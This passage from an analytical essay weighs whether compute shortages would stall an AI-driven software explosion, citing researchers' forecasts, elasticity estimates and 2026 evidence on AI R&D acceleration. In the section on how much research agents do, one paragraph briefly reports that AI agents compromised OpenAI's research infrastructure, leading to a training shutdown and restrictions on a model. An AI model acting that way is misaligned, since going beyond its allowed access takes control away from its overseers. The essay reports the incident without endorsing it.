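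The answers also conflict with the elasticity of 0.7 borrowed from manufacturing. With equal weights on labour and compute, that figure implies that cutting compute to a thirtieth would slow progress to about a tenth of its rate.

Erdil replied that the researchers were imagining a local change, in which one person with few chips can still use the discoveries of colleagues and rivals who have plenty. He said nobody has seen what happens when the whole industry has thirty times less computing power. Besiroglu added that researchers tend to overstate the role of clever ideas. Erdil's objection is serious because in a software explosion every automated researcher would face the shortage at once.

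Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, and Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, offered a thought experiment about slow corporations that doesn't rely on surveys. In one version, a company has all of OpenAI's resources, but its staff think ten times more slowly and its best researcher is as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. Most people would expect that company to progress much more slowly, perhaps by a factor of ten. If so, a company whose staff think ten times faster and are all as good as today's best should gain about as much as the slow one loses. Otherwise, the benefits of better labour would happen to run out at exactly the level of today's human researchers.

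A defender of the compute limit can accept the coincidence. Davidson noted that the slow company wouldn't have time to use the chips it had, while real researchers constantly ask for more. That suggests today's labs are already closer to the compute limit than the slow company would be. He still thought the slow-company argument was probably the strongest one against the near-frontier version of the model. The argument does make a ceiling just above today's pace hard to believe, but it doesn't show where a higher one might be.

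### How far apart the two sides are

Erdil estimated a roughly 10% chance that algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for at least a few consecutive months within the next decade, while the stock of compute no more than doubled. Forethought published Davidson's "very tentative" estimate of a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute would grow by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without new hardware.

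Davidson's event is considerably harder to reach than Erdil's, yet Davidson gave it equal or higher odds. Software efficiency was growing three- to fourfold a year, or about half an order of magnitude, so a pace ten times faster means roughly five or six orders of magnitude a year. Davidson's event requires about that pace, the one Erdil described, to last for most of a year. Erdil's could be over in three months, after a gain of sixteen- to thirtyfold.

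But only Erdil's estimate had a deadline. He gave remote work about a 30% chance of being fully automated within ten years, and didn't expect AI research to be much easier to automate. If the acceleration has to wait for that automation, his 10% overall implies about a one-in-three chance once it arrives, which is inside Davidson's range. This inference is rough, because research could speed up before full automation, but it suggests that Erdil and Davidson disagree more about when AI will be able to do the research than about what would happen next.

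Erdil called his own arguments "not very strong" and thought that if they failed, a software singularity was about as likely as not. Davidson wrote that he found it hard to tell whether he disagreed with Epoch AI's conclusion. Besiroglu told Patel that the chance of a software-only singularity was "quite high" if human-level AI arrived by 2027, because compute would have had little time to grow and most of the progress must have come from software.

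### Attempts to measure the elasticity

In August 2025, Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, replaced the manufacturing figure with an estimate based on data from AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more compute per employee, compute and labor are good substitutes.

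Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 using raw compute as the input, which would mean that compute puts no ceiling on research. They then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could pay for. The cost of such an experiment had risen faster than wages, and the elasticity fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. The standard errors were 0.66 and 0.42, even after allowing for guesswork in the data. The elasticity is therefore more than two standard errors above 1 or below it, depending on which input is used.

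There are reasons to doubt both versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption in effect holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warned that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. But adding the size of training runs to the regression completely changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if the raw-compute version were correct.

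Their theory also shows that compute can prevent an explosion even when it sets no ceiling. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion requires r to exceed 1, as before. If it is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research must exceed 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour's share of research is similar, the product is only 0.4 to 0.6. On these numbers, returns at an elasticity of 1 are well below what an explosion requires, unless better software also reduces the compute needed for experiments. Davidson believed they were comfortably high enough.

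In September 2026, Chan and colleagues, including Davidson and scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic, described the evidence on compute as "mixed". They think the answer depends on whether useful experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at the largest scales, but they already extrapolate some results from very small models and could get better at it.

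Cunningham and colleagues also call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and propose tests that only the labs can run. A lab could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare their progress. A cheaper test would be to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Besiroglu had already called on labs to publish what they know, since some have several training teams with different resources. He doubted that this would settle much, because the differences between teams are small compared with the imbalance between labour and computing power that an explosion would create, and labs rarely fund very lopsided projects. Cunningham and colleagues suggested using AI agents as the extra labour, which would help test larger imbalances because a lab can multiply its agents much faster than its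 staff. Erdil's objection about spillovers would remain, because a team short of chips could still learn from the rest of the lab.

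## How the argument has fared against events up to December 2026

### The forecasts of April 2025

In April 2025, Erdil's median forecast for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years, and he gave it roughly a 30% chance of happening within ten. On Patel's podcast that month, he gave the year as 2045 and said he meant literally everything a remote worker does. Besiroglu expected it about five years sooner. Both forecasts are now more than a year and a half old, and the two may have changed their minds since.

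Erdil relied mainly on revenue, because no benchmark measures how much remote work AI can do. Labour receives about 60% of US output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, so remote work in the US is worth about $7.4 trillion a year. He put the world figure at $20 trillion, allowing for the smaller share of such jobs elsewhere. Revenue at the chip maker NVIDIA, his best proxy for spending on AI, would reach that level in 7 to 8 years if it kept growing exponentially.

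He expected growth to slow. NVIDIA had been adding a fairly constant $20 billion of annualised revenue each quarter since early 2023. Internet companies' revenue had doubled every year in the 1990s, but its growth then slowed about tenfold. In his preferred forecast, the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. He admitted that the date of full automation depends on this figure, but thought any slowdown at all would put it decades away.

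That last claim is too strong. Revenue needs 7.6 doublings to grow from the roughly $100 billion that customers spent on NVIDIA's chips in 2024 to $20 trillion. If the first doubling takes a year and growth never slows, reaching $20 trillion takes under eight years. If growth slows by 10% with each doubling, it takes about 11 years, rising to 18 years with a 20% slowdown and 33 years with a 30% slowdown.

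Erdil reached a similar date by estimating how much computing power would be available. He expected the first AI systems able to do all remote work to need at least as much computation as the people they replaced. At the end of 2024, NVIDIA's data-centre chips could together do about 4×10^21 operations a second. Erdil estimated that a human brain does 10^15, which made the chips equal to four million brains. If chip prices kept falling and the world spent $10 trillion a year on chips, their total computing power in 20 years would be about ten times that of all human brains.

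By Besiroglu's count, AI had gained a major capability, such as game playing, language or abstract reasoning, about every three years, each time with roughly a thousandfold increase in compute. He suggested that agency, coherence over long tasks and full multimodal understanding might still be missing. But he saw room for compute to grow only another 1,000 to 10,000 times before computing took a sizeable share of world output.

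### What they said would change their minds

Patel asked what would show them they were wrong. Besiroglu's main example was a model that could download any game released after its training data ended and finish it without tutorials. He also said he would change his mind quite a lot if OpenAI's revenue reached $500 billion. Reaching $100 billion would not be enough, because he already thought that about 40% likely.

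OpenAI is still far from $500 billion. In October 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* relayed a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. Anthropic has done better. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that Anthropic was speeding up revenue growth at the frontier, though it might slow after catching up with OpenAI.

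Todd also thought the price of compute might be rising, which would count against Erdil's argument. In 2025 Erdil observed that AI companies earned only about $10,000 a year per high-end chip, no more than when ChatGPT came out, and he wouldn't have been surprised if that figure fell by 2030. If customers are bidding up the price of chips, they are probably getting more value from each one.

There is less evidence on the game test. The most relevant paper in METR's *Notes*, a series of short papers from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, dates from March 2026 and describes having Claude Opus 4.6 rebuild two commercial card games as text programs. That is a programming task, so it is little evidence about whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game by playing it.

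Erdil had also predicted that AI would be able to book a flight by the end of 2025, but he didn't consider this important because nobody's whole job is booking flights. Agents can now get through some real websites, though not always as intended. According to a Verge report relayed by AI Forecast Ledger, Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that Claude had submitted incomplete visa applications through a US State Department site. That would be a serious mistake in an office job, and Erdil thought this kind of reliability was a large part of what AI lacked.

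### Mathematics and the order of automation

The authors were much too pessimistic about mathematics. Erdil told Patel that he had never seen a reasoning model come up with a mathematical concept that seemed even slightly interesting to a mathematician. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The solution shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies this.

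This doesn't refute their view of research as a whole. Moravec's paradox implies that AI should master mathematics early, and Besiroglu distinguished between solving a clearly stated problem and deciding which problems or directions are worth pursuing. Mathematicians had stated the Navier–Stokes problem long before any AI worked on it. Choosing problems is a bigger part of AI research, and people still do most of the choosing there. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that the company's staff still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write.

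The same report counts somewhat against the prediction that AI will take over much ordinary work before it can fully take over research. At OpenAI, use of coding agents was growing faster among researchers than on other teams. This is only one company, and a lab's researchers are among the people most willing to use AI agents, but OscarD cited that willingness as the reason to expect AI research to be automated first.

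Coding is also where much of the money has come from. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) put the annualised revenue of Anthropic's Claude Code at over $2.5 billion. But a study that Ars Technica covered in October found that coding agents produced more code without increasing the amount of software shipped, because people had to review all the code. That supports Erdil and Barnett's view that the remaining human tasks hold back partial automation. It also suggests that ordinary companies will be slow to automate, which makes it more likely that the labs will automate first.

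### How much research the agents do

By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Until June, they had worked less than the humans. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. By October the median had reached $2,400, and Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users were using up to $23,000 a day.

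OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, gives the best figures on what the agents achieve. In October, agents working unaided completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

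In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used OpenAI's data and similar data from Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. Extrapolation from benchmarks suggests that the best models of September 2026 should succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. The figure from OpenAI's internal data is about 12 minutes, 133 times smaller, and the figure from Google's is about 9 minutes. Erdil had made a related complaint to Patel that METR's test tasks are compact and have clear measures of success, while real research is vague and takes place inside huge codebases.

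Naam's comparison has weaknesses. Some of the tasks that researchers hand over may be impossible for anyone, and Anthropic, which has published less data, may be ahead of both companies. But a twofold improvement in seven months is fast even from a low base, and faster than one would expect from a forecast that put full automation two decades away.

None of this directly tests whether scarce compute would stall a software explosion. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than at any time since its records began in January 2025, but OpenAI says its available compute had also grown significantly. It thinks compute may become a more important limit as agents remove others.

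A security incident at OpenAI provided better evidence of how much its researchers want more chips. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the service it used for training. On 7 August it put further restrictions on its new Astra model. In the following week, the number of chips running reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers gave more chips to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. They evidently had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips, as Erdil and Barnett would expect, but it isn't clear how useful those extra experiments were.

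### The sudden improvement in pretraining

The most striking sign of acceleration is in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data on 13 models since GPT-3.5. On a logarithmic scale, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster, whereas standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

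That probably didn't happen on a fixed stock of chips. If it had, it would be strong evidence against the compute limit. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous comment on LessWrong, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and caught up through a series of larger training runs. The data fit this fairly well. As Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so part of the contrast comes from how flat the earlier line was.

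On the other side, Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who thinks a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. Both explanations could be partly right, and the loss figures alone aren't enough to distinguish between them.

The measure has problems. Mowshowitz points to a change in how OpenAI's models split text into pieces, which could distort comparisons with the oldest models, and notes that the test data are a small sample. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in December and pointed out that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. The broader capability indices don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports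 that METR offered a hypothesis for this mismatch on 5 December, which is that models may differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

While Erdil's published median was 2045, the AI Futures Project was moving its forecasts much closer to the present. Two of its milestones concern automating work at AI labs. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading lab would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher is so good at research that a lab would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

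| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo gives 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | The whole group thinks 2027 likely |

The April change came mostly from METR's estimates of the longest coding tasks that AI can do. Kokotajlo came to believe that this length was doubling every four months rather than every five and a half, and he lowered the length he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of human work to one. But in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a figure later revised to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland,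 Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the dates only slightly but added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up coding and one based on revenue, the measure Erdil had preferred.

The large revision in November followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of an effect that large by then had been less than 4%.

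They now give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Erdil gave a 30% chance that remote work would be fully automated by 2035. These events differ slightly, because employers could take years to adopt an AI that can do the work, but the gap between the forecasts is large, and at least one side will look badly wrong fairly soon.

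The November forecast relies heavily on evidence that outsiders can't check. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The pseudonymous nostalgebraist offers one in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody attributed this to AI agents, which were too weak at the time. Anthropic's models went through a similar change in late 2025, and the company may simply have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later.

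Epoch AI's data support the first half of that story. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its capability index to April 2024, around the rise of reasoning models. Epoch's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration in three of four measures. The exception was a measure in which models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on.

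If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's acceleration was a single step and should not be extrapolated into a feedback loop. But METR thought AI was the main cause, and its view deserves some weight because it had access to Anthropic's internal evidence. Some public evidence also supports that view. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI, and METR's Thomas Kwa argued in July that this implies coding agents have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity.

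Even a true 1.7-fold speed-up wouldn't settle the argument about compute. If labour and compute have equal weights and compute stays fixed, that speed-up would take 3.4 times as much research labour at the elasticity of 0.7 that Erdil and Barnett borrowed from manufacturing, and 2.9 times as much at an elasticity of 1, which puts no ceiling on the speed-up. Those figures are too close to tell apart with today's measurements. Erdil's own test, a tenfold acceleration while compute no more than doubles, is still far from being met.

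### Mechanize and software engineering

When Leong called it irresponsible for Mechanize to automate software engineering first, Barnett replied that a software singularity was unlikely and that faster AI progress would be good anyway. The evidence from 2026 weakens the first part of that reply. If AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, and coding agents account for much of AI's contribution, then training AI to write software speeds up AI research whether or not it leads to a software singularity.

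Mechanize was also working on a skill that the labs' agents still lack. Agents at OpenAI fail at three quarters of the tasks that involve writing code to serve models, and better training environments for software engineering are one way to fix that. The Chinese report on Google's deal with Mechanize said the purpose was to make up for Google's weakness in AI coding. The second part of Barnett's reply depends on the risks being small, but not on how likely an explosion is.
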